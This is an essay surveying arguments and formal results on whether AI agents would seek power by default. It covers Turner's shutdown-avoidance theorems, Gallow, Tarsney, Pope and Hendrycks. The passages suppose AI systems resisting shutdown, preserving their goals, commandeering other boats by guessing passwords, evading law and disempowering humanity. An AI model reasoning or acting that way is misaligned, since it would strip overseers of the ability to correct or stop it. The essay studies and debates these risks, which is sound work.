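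Thorstad's claims are about "a wide range" of agents. Dung's argument needs only one agent that can disempower humanity and tries to. Suppose that each new system has a 1% chance of being such an agent and that companies and governments build 200 systems. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such agent is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But they probably wouldn't be independent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways. If the systems all failed together or not at all, the probability would be 1%, but a failure would leave 200 dangerous systems and no safe ones to help against them.

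Dung also considers whether an AI's motives might be as messy as a person's. Many quirks could keep such an AI from seeking power, just as some people avoid power because they dislike attention. He replies that we couldn't predict what such an AI would want, and that only a small fraction of logically possible goals involve human wellbeing. This isn't very convincing, because training doesn't pick goals at random from all the possible ones. He also suggests that current training methods may produce strict optimisers, since the reward seems to determine a model's final goal. But evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that wanted food and sex, so a reward needn't become the goal of the agent it trains.

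These replies mostly give reasons to worry that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit might be true, and Thorstad doesn't claim to have ruled it out.

### The scale of a goal

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that the usefulness of power leads to dangerous behaviour only in agents that meet two conditions. Their final goals must be large enough in scale to benefit from great power, and they must recognise the means to those goals and pursue those means even when this leads to extreme outcomes. He thought it wasn't yet clear that advanced AI would meet both conditions.

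The same task can meet or fail the condition about scale, depending on how the goal is set. Suppose an AI operates a boat that removes 10 tonnes of plastic a day from the sea. Its goal could take any of these forms:

| Version of the goal | What the AI has reason to seek | What it has little reason to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded: remove 1,000 tonnes | A working boat, 100 days of running time, perhaps a spare boat | A large fleet |
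| Short-term: remove as much as possible in five days | Anything useful that it can get quickly | Anything that takes longer to pay off |
| Rule-constrained: remove as much as possible, but never use anything without its owner's consent | Boats, money and influence that people willingly give or sell | Anything it would have to take |
| Open-ended: keep the amount of plastic in the sea as low as possible forever | Control over shipping and plastic production, and lasting protection from shutdown | Almost nothing that would add to its power |

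For 100 days, the AI with the bounded goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. After that it has no such reason, unless it keeps checking its work as Bostrom's machine does with its 32 paperclips.

A deadline limits how much time is worth spending on gaining power. Suppose the AI could stop work for four days to build a second boat and then collect 20 tonnes a day. Over T days, it would collect 10T tonnes if it didn't build the boat and 20(T − 4) if it did, so building is worthwhile only if T is more than 8. In five days, it would collect 50 tonnes without the second boat and 20 with it; in a year, it would collect 3,650 without it and 7,220 with it. A plan to take over the world's shipyards would presumably take much longer than four days, so it would be useless for a five-day goal. But a short deadline gives the AI no reason to avoid power it can get quickly. If it could take control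 of ten other boats in an hour by guessing their passwords, it could collect almost 550 tonnes in its five days.

The rule about consent would stop the AI from doing that. It could still buy boats, persuade governments to ban plastic bags, and perhaps end up owning most of the world's shipyards, all with the consent of the people it dealt with. But if breaking the rule only counted as a loss of 100 tonnes, the AI would still take the ten boats, because they would bring in about 500 tonnes more. And if the AI wanted there to be as few thefts as possible, instead of refusing to steal, it would have a new open-ended goal and a reason to control anyone who might become a thief.

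Only the open-ended goal clearly gives the AI a reason to seek unlimited power. People keep producing plastic, so the work is never finished. Unless the AI also cares about people, it would have a reason to stop them by any means that worked. Even then, Ngo's other condition matters, because an AI that had learned to collect plastic with boats, and mostly kept to what it had learned, might never consider taking over the plastic industry or might stop well short of it.

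Many of the tasks people give to AI are bounded or short-term, and Ngo notes that developers always train agents in small-scale environments. But he gives reasons why larger goals might develop. Humans evolved in small groups, and selection never favoured caring about events on the other side of the world or several centuries ahead, yet some people now devote their lives to such things. An AI rewarded for gathering resources in training might develop the goal of gathering as many as possible. Developers may also deliberately aim for larger goals, since an AI that runs a company would have to consider the effects of its decisions over years or decades.

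Evolution gave people a direct desire for power, so it's hard to tell how much of their power-seeking comes from reasoning about its uses. Ngo also points out that humans took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, as many individuals each made a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. This counts against treating humans as proof that intelligent agents work out the value of power and then seek it. But it also suggests that a large number of AI systems with modest goals could together gain a great deal of power.

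One defender of Bostrom's argument thought that sceptics had the burden of proof, and compared an AI's goals to the map of a distant Earth-sized planet. We can be very confident that the map wouldn't look like Earth's, because only a tiny fraction of possible maps do. The defender argued that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are safe, so we should likewise expect an AI's goals to be dangerous unless somebody shows otherwise. A critic replied that nobody understands the range of possible goals well enough to say how few are safe. The critic also thought the argument was circular, because it assumes that goals are unbounded by default and then concludes that bounded ones are hard to get. The defender denied that it was circular, but conceded a good chance of being wrong.

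### Whether power-seeking is the default

The disagreement became more public in January 2026, when Amodei published his essay. In the pessimistic argument as he describes it, developers train an AI to do many kinds of task, such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the AI learns either to want power or to reason its way towards power whenever it has a task. It then does the same in the real world. This version explains how an agent might come to pursue what would be useful to it, a step that Bostrom's "implying" leaves out.

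Amodei thinks this is a vague argument with hidden assumptions, which pessimists mistake for a proof. He mainly criticises the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which gives them many humanlike motives and "personas". Later training seems mostly to select among these personas rather than give the model an entirely new goal. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the means itself.

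He concludes that misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles. But he accepts a weaker argument that AI systems behave in many strange ways their developers didn't intend, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that in a powerful enough system it could threaten everyone. An AI might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality and want power for its own sake, rather than for the instrumental reasons Bostrom describes.

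The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that Amodei misrepresents his opponents, who don't assume that an AI has a single goal. He argues that power is useful for any goal or set of goals that doesn't directly conflict with having it. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says that writers talk about a machine that only wants paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that a machine that wanted paperclips, staples and a hundred other things would act the same way.

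Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals doesn't matter in itself, but their content does, as it did for the delivery robot that also wanted to obey its operator. A model that learned its motives from human writing might care about people, as Thorstad does. Whether this would restrain it depends on how much it cared about them compared with everything else it wanted.

Zvi also argues that an agent can seek power without judging actions by their results. An agent that followed moral rules would still want more power within those rules, as the AI with the boat would if it bought up shipyards. He expects more advanced models to lose the psychological complexity of current ones, which he sees as a way of coping with their limitations. The evidence on inconsistent choosers doesn't support a prediction that strong. Competition may remove habits that waste resources, but a perfectly consistent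 agent can still care about people.

Other critics of Amodei say that seeking power is useful as a matter of fact, whatever current models are like. Yudkowsky, for example, says that certain actions would lead to more paperclips, and that this is a truth about the world rather than about any particular machine. Thorstad calls this claim Goal Realization. But training produces an agent whose habits and values affect which plans it considers, so its plans are not a random selection from all those that would work. An AI working as a programmer might recognise that taking over the world would slightly raise its chances of finishing a piece of software, but still spend its time thinking about the software, because training has shaped it to do that.

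One critic answers that an AI that didn't seek power in some form wouldn't be powerful enough for what people want to do with it. The critic adds that even if someone built an AI that was powerful enough without seeking power, someone else could build a stronger one that did seek it. A defender of Amodei accepts that people may have an incentive to build power-seeking AI, but replies that this is a different argument because it predicts what reckless people will choose to build, not what an AI will want by default.

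## What the mathematical models of power-seeking prove

Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically what an AI would seek by default. They draw a final goal at random and ask which choices would be best for most goals. Similarly, someone could predict that most drivers leaving a village will take the main road, even without knowing where any of them is going. The random draw represents our ignorance of what the AI will want, not a prediction that engineers will choose its goals at random.

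### Turner's theorems

The best-known results come from the AI researcher Alexander Turner. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, such as the squares of a maze, together with the actions available in each state and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. The reward function represents the agent's final goal.

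A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. A reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it is one step away and about 3.5 if it is ten steps away.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they average the best result the agent could get from a state over all the reward functions it might have:

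POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

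Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a shutdown, the agent stays in a single state forever, so its POWER is the average reward of one state, 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. With three such states, its POWER is 3/4. If the agent can move between two states but can stay put in only one of them, its POWER is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because it can visit the other state at most every second step.

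Turner and colleagues prove two theorems about options:

- **States with more options have more power.** If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't enter in any other way. If the options in one region include a copy of those in the other, then for most reward functions it is at least as good to enter the region with more options.

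A "copy" is the same pattern of possible routes with some of the states swapped. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states. An option is better in "most" of these versions if at least as many make it better than the alternative as make it worse. The proof shows that if a version makes the smaller region better, swapping its rewards with those of its copy gives a version that makes the larger region better. So the smaller region can never be better in more versions than the larger one.

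For example, suppose an agent at a junction can either shut down or enter a corridor with three rooms and stay forever in whichever room it prefers. The rewards 9, 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four final states, shutdown and the three rooms, in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. An agent patient enough to care only about its final state will therefore avoid shutdown in three quarters of the assignments. An agent that cares only about its next reward will compare shutdown with the corridor and ignore the rooms. If the rewards for shutdown and the corridor are drawn at random in the same way, that agent will shut down half the time.

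For a small world of this kind, Turner and colleagues had proved only that at least half of the versions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to at least three quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The proportion could be much higher in larger worlds. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive gives access to thousands of others. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death best for Pac-Man.

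The original theorems apply to agents that always act optimally, in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Even then, the option with the most POWER isn't always the best one for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so an option can have the most POWER because it is far better for a few goals, even if another option is slightly better for most.

Turner and Tadepalli extended the work to other decision-makers, including some that learn from experience and some that choose at random. Many of these are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. The agent at the junction would still avoid shutdown three times out of four if it chose among the four final states at random with equal probability. The result comes from the number of outcomes on each side, so it doesn't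 require intelligence or even a goal. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) built on the same model to argue that power-seeking can be probable in trained agents.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he denies that they support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would make an AI that was already trying to take over harder to stop, but it gives us no reason to expect an AI to try.

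Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower others.

One of the two arguments Thorstad considers for the conjecture is that an agent might take as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But disempowering people could remove options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options might still not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

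Power in the theorems is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek this kind of power to save the whales or drink green tea. This weakens the other argument, that the theorems already show that agents seek power.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that if the theorems did identify a danger, it would be easy to fix. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has six states and the corridor still has three rooms. The best of the nine outcomes is then in Dreamland for two thirds of goals, so by the reasoning of the theorems, most agents would go there.

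Defenders of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but they would then be committed to saying that teaching AI systems about Dreamland removes the danger. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the six states are much the same and value them equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it abandons the method of counting outcomes. If six states can be equivalent to one, the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

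The reply does not rule out a more careful count. If the agent values all six Dreamland states equally, they count as one outcome, and one of the three rooms is again the best outcome three times out of four. But if the agent is also indifferent between the rooms, there are only two outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the better one. To count correctly, we need to know which differences the agent cares about, but the method was supposed to work without information about its goals.

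Another critic of Turner's work similarly argues that POWER depends on how we describe states. If each state includes a log of every action so far, the world becomes a branching tree in which no two histories lead to the same state. The critic argues that any of Turner's environments can be rewritten as such a tree with the same number of branches everywhere. Every state then has equal POWER if the rewards are independent, even though the agent's situation hasn't really changed.

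### Rearranged values and real agents

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Of the 24 ways to rearrange these four numbers, 18 make one of the crimes his best option. This doesn't show that he could easily have become a criminal, because his genes and upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

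Thorstad thinks the same is true of a superintelligence that can learn values and has had reasonably good training. Such a system wouldn't need perfect moral judgement to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Critics may doubt that training is this reliable, but the original theorems don't model training, so they can't settle the question.

Turner and colleagues accept that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they think it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

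Turner later became much more critical of the result. In a May 2023 note at the top of the forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and says it gives a very unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. In the theorems, the reward represents what the agent wants, but an agent needn't adopt the reward it was trained on as its goal. Turner considers the later work on retargetable decision-makers more realistic in this respect.

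### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, allows for a wider range of desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. A "world" in his model is a complete way that things could turn out, and Sia's desires give every world a number. Gallow draws these numbers at random under three conditions:

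- The average value is the same for every world.
- A value above this average is as likely as one the same distance below it.
- Learning how much Sia values some worlds gives no information about how much she values the others.

The description of a world includes what Sia chooses, so she can care about the choice itself as well as its results. If she loves calculating digits of pi, she may not want to stop calculating to turn humanity into computers, even if this would let her calculate more digits later. Gallow calls such decisions "grand world" decisions. He notes that many formal studies, including Turner's, leave such preferences out.

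Given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But when there are three or more, some are more likely than others to be her favourite. Suppose one act leads to a single world, a second to one of two equally likely worlds, and a third to one of four. If the values of all the worlds come from the same bell curve, Sia will choose the first act about 38% of the time, the second 33%, and the third 29%. The value of a gamble is an average of several worlds, and averages are less often extreme, so a gamble is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. Sia therefore has a slight bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

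Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Changing her desires leads to one world, while keeping them lets her choose whichever of two worlds she prefers. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, then two times out of three the best world will be one in which she keeps her desires. This assumes that Sia judges all three worlds by her present desires, although *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

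Sia's remaining bias is towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose a game offers her a different prize each day for ten days. She can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that she will wait on the first day.

### Why Gallow finds no general drive to survive

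An agent that wants more choices later doesn't necessarily want to stay alive, because it can be biased towards acts that could lead to more choices even if they might kill it. In Gallow's example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game can last up to ten rounds, only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while ten begin with a round of roulette. Gallow finds that if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

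Gallow also finds no general bias towards technology, resources or cognitive enhancement. If anything, Sia seems to leave more to chance by enhancing her mind, since she can't know in advance what she would choose afterwards. And if her only desire is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay her.

It is also unclear whether Sia's biases would favour eliminating humanity. The world might be more predictable without people, but the result of attacking them would depend on their response, which could be very hard to predict. A future without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents often force us to make decisions.

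Even where a bias exists, an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but they probably won't choose either.

### Actions that improve a later position

In a discussion of Gallow's draft, Jeremy Gillen objected that none of the models includes anything like the actions on Bostrom's list. Technology and resources are useful because they make an agent better able to get what it wants later. Gillen described a world where an agent can make a million small changes, or spend its first move improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes.

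Gallow's result implies that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans. Gillen accepted this but said the relevant question is whether the best plan will probably begin with getting better technology. It may well do so even if no single plan has an advantage over any other.

For a smaller example, suppose an agent starts at 0 on a number line and has ten turns to reach a target. It can move up to one space per turn, or spend its first turn building a cart and then move up to three spaces per turn. It can reach the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 on foot, or the 55 from −27 to 27 with the cart. If all 55 are equally likely to be the target, the agent needs the cart for 34 of them, or 62%, and can still reach the other 21 with it.

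Gallow replied that he wasn't confident about what an agent with random desires would do in Gillen's world. More plans might begin with better technology, which would make the agent more likely to pursue it, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which would make the agent less likely to do so. Gillen answered that one could design the world to remove both biases by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same.

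The disagreement seems to depend on what Sia's desires are about. The agent with the cart cares only about where it finishes, so a greater range is useful to it. Gallow's Sia may care about every detail of how she gets there, and have an unrelated desire about each possible journey. If so, the cart helps her only by making more journeys possible.

Other readers of Gallow's draft thought such unrelated desires were unrealistic. If we learn that Sia loves a world with a thousand paperclips, we should expect her to like one with a thousand and one. Greater control over the world is more likely to help Sia if she values similar worlds similarly, but that she does so is another assumption about what she wants.

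### Tarsney's four kinds of greater power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) aims for a more general result than earlier theorems, which he thinks rely too much on particular assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings. For example, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that divides its resources among separate regions, with fixed rules for how each region changes and how resources produce more resources.

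Tarsney's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. At each point, it has a set of available "lotteries", which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about through its choices. It has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random from a distribution that favors no outcome over another and rules out no combination of utilities, except that he excludes agents that value every outcome equally, because they have no goal. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

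He proves different results for four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another.

| Type of greater power | What the stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries of the weaker position, and others | More than half the time |
| Interiority | All the lotteries of the weaker position, with room to improve on them in every direction | Always (with probability 1) |
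| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, but after swapping some outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, but after swapping some outcomes | More than half the time |

As an example of inclusion, one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and juice. If customers' preferences are random, one third like juice best and go to the second café. The rest can get their favourite at either café, so if they choose by tossing a coin, two thirds of all customers end up at the café with the longer menu.

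Interiority is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a weak position lets the agent give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. A strong position lets it give any one of them an 80% chance, with 10% for each of the others. The strong position is better whichever outcome the agent likes best.

Such an agent would also take a risk to reach the strong position. If it values only one of the three outcomes, its chance of getting that outcome is 50% in the weak position and 80% in the strong one. It would therefore accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending up with nothing it values, because 0.625 × 80% is 50%. If it likes two outcomes equally and dislikes the third, its chances of getting something it likes are 75% and 90%, so it would accept a risk of only up to about 17%.

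Permuted inclusion is closer to Turner's idea of a copy. A café with coffee and juice would serve everything that a café with only tea does if tea and coffee swapped places. The café with coffee and juice has a random customer's favourite two times out of three. But a wider range doesn't always help. Suppose one machine dispenses coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and juice with probability 1/6. Another machine has two buttons. The first swaps the probabilities of coffee and tea, so it gives coffee 1/3 of the time, tea 1/2 and juice 1/6. The second gives coffee 1/6 of the time, tea 2/3 and juice 1/6. Anyone who prefers coffee to tea should use the first machine, and anyone who prefers tea should use the other. The second button doesn't attract anyone who would otherwise have used the first machine, so each machine gets half the customers.

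These results give some support to Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had died, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries as death. Free information doesn't take away any options, because an agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may increase power in the sense of interiority, if they make an agent better at pursuing any goal it might have. Tarsney acknowledges that these arguments are somewhat idealised, particularly the one about resources.

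Gallow warns that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's goals without giving anything up, then of course it is useful. The ability to dance the Macarena is also useful if having it requires no sacrifice, but nobody expects this to make robots dance. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but informative. The results also help show when an agent would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, as in the example of the strong and weak positions.

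### When power can't be ranked

Real options rarely fit any of Tarsney's four definitions, because almost every choice closes off something that another would have left open. A better definition can't fully solve this problem. Tarsney proves that no definition can both rank every possible position by power and predict, whenever two positions differ in power, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

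Suppose there are four outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and then gets one of the other three at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success in the first position | Chance of success in the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
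| One particular outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the first position, and one that is hard to please should choose the second. To predict which choice is more likely, we need to know which kind of agent is more common, and we can't learn that by treating all outcomes alike.

Instrumental convergence is a better guide to an agent's behaviour when the agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. An expected utility maximiser that could get either would be tempted to try unless it already had very good prospects or would lose too much in the attempt. An AI far more capable than everyone else might have such an opportunity. If AI systems instead have many powerful rivals, none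 of them may be able to get close to absolute power, and seeking more power may be risky or mean giving up other things they want. Instrumental convergence would then be a much poorer guide to what they will do.

Someone can have even absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so eager to please that they would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them has the power to get any pizza. Power leads to conflict when people want different toppings and won't give way.

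### What counts as most goals

Most of these results assume that the agent maximises expected utility or reward, and competition may not produce such agents. Turner and Tadepalli relax this assumption, but they still need a way to define which goals or settings are typical.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose objects that nobody has found a non-arbitrary way to measure the space of possible minds. She and others argue that counting possible goals is informative only if we have reason to treat them as equally likely. One critic of Gallow's draft thought the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that real training methods produce, and saw no good reason to think it favours dangerous goals.

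Gallow defends his random draw as a charitable reading of Bostrom's argument. He thinks we should treat an AI's desires as a random sample if intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and designers don't shape those desires carefully. He asks critics which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney uses a random draw for a similar purpose but doesn't claim that real AI systems will have nearly random goals. His results give some reason to expect power-seeking unless training prevents it, and he thinks even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

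How often the agent at the junction shuts down depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If its highest reward is equally likely to fall on shutdown and on each of the three rooms, it shuts down 25% of the time. If training makes that reward ten times as likely to fall on shutdown as on any one room, the agent shuts down about 77% of the time. If training makes it only a tenth as likely, the agent shuts down about 3% of the time.

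## Whether AI training and competition between AI systems work like natural selection

The goals real AI systems end up with matter more than how often a randomly chosen goal favours avoiding shutdown. Training and competition both affect those goals. Training adjusts one network to improve its score. Competition comes afterwards, when people and firms copy some finished systems and drop others. Writers on AI compare both processes with natural selection, but the comparison may work for one and not the other.

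### How gradient descent changes a network

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers usually adjust the weights by gradient descent, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on some examples.
2. Measure how far its outputs are from the right ones. This number is the loss.
3. Calculate, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the loss, and by how much.
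4. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, then start again with new examples.

Suppose a tiny network has one weight, w, and predicts the price of a flat by multiplying its size by w. If w is 2, the size is 3 and the true price is 9, the network predicts 6. The loss is the squared error, 3² = 9. At w = 2, the loss falls at a rate of 18 per unit increase in w. If the developer sets the step size to 0.01, w rises by 0.18, the next prediction is 6.54, and the loss falls to about 6.05.

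A language model first learns in this way to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which a person or program grades the model's attempts at a task.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population, which affects how brains grow and learn | The weights of one network, which produce its behaviour directly |
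| How often | Once a generation | After every batch of examples or attempts |
| Feedback | How many offspring each organism leaves | A calculated direction of improvement for every weight |
| What carries over | Genes, and in humans some of what each generation has learned | Everything stored in the weights |

Evolution has nothing like the third step. A mutation that sharpens a fox's hearing may occur alongside one that weakens its teeth, and selection acts only on how well the fox survives and reproduces with both. Reinforcement learning is a little closer to evolution, because a long attempt may receive a single grade, but the calculation still turns that grade into an adjustment for every weight.

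Evolution and gradient descent both reward a motive only through its effects, so two networks that give the same answers have the same loss, even if their motives differ.

### What evolution suggests about trained goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the standard terms for this problem. It calls a training process a base optimiser, and a trained network that itself searches for good options a mesa-optimiser. The goal guiding the network's search might differ from the one its developers trained it on, even if both led to the same behaviour throughout training. As an example, the paper gives natural selection, which produced humans with objectives different from its own.

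Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Selection favoured ancestors who found high-energy food, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. Somebody who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's goals to be just as loosely connected to its training. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, the pessimist briefly defends this kind of reasoning. The pessimist concedes that gradient descent differs from natural selection, but thinks the lesson still holds because human evolution is our only example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

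Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the differences between evolution and AI training matter. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and methods for controlling its goals stop working. People who expect one often point to how suddenly humans surpassed other animals.

Pope's explanation for that leap is that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a brain, the brain learns for a lifetime, and death then wipes out nearly everything it learned. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one that evolution makes. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Even if only one part in ten thousand survived, Pope estimates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers can't get a similar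 leap by starting to preserve what is learned, because they already put most of their computing power into one long learning process and keep the results. Pope accepts that AI progress could still become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but those would be different mechanisms, which researchers could study directly.

Pope's objection to the argument about goals is similar. The pessimists describe humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. He replies that a person who grows up among supermarkets and contraceptives is a new training run, because her brain learns from its own rewards throughout her life, and fitness was never one of those rewards. Evolution also can't correct a child who starts learning the wrong thing, whereas a developer can check a model and retrain it.

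This is a good reason not to predict how far an AI's goals will stray from how far ours did. But it doesn't fully explain the sucralose example, because the taste for sweetness is largely inborn. Selection built it in one environment, and it now operates in another. Pope prefers to compare AI training with a person's own learning, but that doesn't help much either, since a child whose parents reward piano practice with sweets may come to love music, sweets, praise or none of these. The analogy with evolution also matters less because there is direct evidence from AI training. The agent that learned to value keys instead of the chests they opened shows that training can produce an unintended goal.

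None of this supports global goal-directedness. If humans are the model for what training produces, we should expect an AI with a collection of drives, since evolved creatures execute adaptations instead of pursuing fitness. A mesa-optimiser needn't have a global goal either, since it may only optimise locally. If Pope is right, the best guide to an AI's goals is what its developers train it to do, and most current training consists of many separate tasks. Anyone who expects an AI to have a single lifelong goal has to argue for it from the training itself, perhaps on the grounds that the tasks are becoming longer and more varied.

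### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

Evolution can also affect AI through competition between finished systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that this competition will probably make the most influential systems selfish. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which Hendrycks calls variation, retention (inheritance, or any other resemblance to earlier versions) and differential fitness.

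None of these conditions requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three. He expects companies and armies to want different systems for different jobs. He also expects developers to build new systems from parts of old ones or imitate rivals, and the systems that work best to attract more users and imitators.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate sooner, which helps the lion spread his genes even though he knows nothing about genetics. Similarly, Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and another that is so involved in a company's daily work that removing it would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to be running a year later, even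 if it has no wish to survive.

He expects competition to favour other unpleasant traits in the same way. A firm might replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives its AI more options than a rival's. An AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Firms that keep a person checking every decision will be slower than firms that don't, so people will hand over more control to AI systems. Once AI systems design their successors, a generation might last minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon stop mattering.

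The three conditions are enough for some kind of selection, but they don't establish which traits it will favour. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, doesn't establish this either, so we still have to find out whether selfish systems are copied more than others.

Suppose two assistants, one hard to remove and one easy to remove, start with equal numbers of customers and gain no new ones. Each year, 90% of customers keep the first and 80% keep the second. After ten years, the hard-to-remove assistant has about 76% of the remaining customers. If buyers instead hear that it is hard to remove, and only 72% keep it each year, the easy-to-remove assistant ends up with more customers. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section apart from experimental results.) The three conditions hold in both cases, but being hard to remove becomes more common in the first case and less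 common in the second.

### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a similar point in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI with dogs. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others, so dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions. Yet breeders have often produced meek, obedient animals, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and AI fits this definition because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

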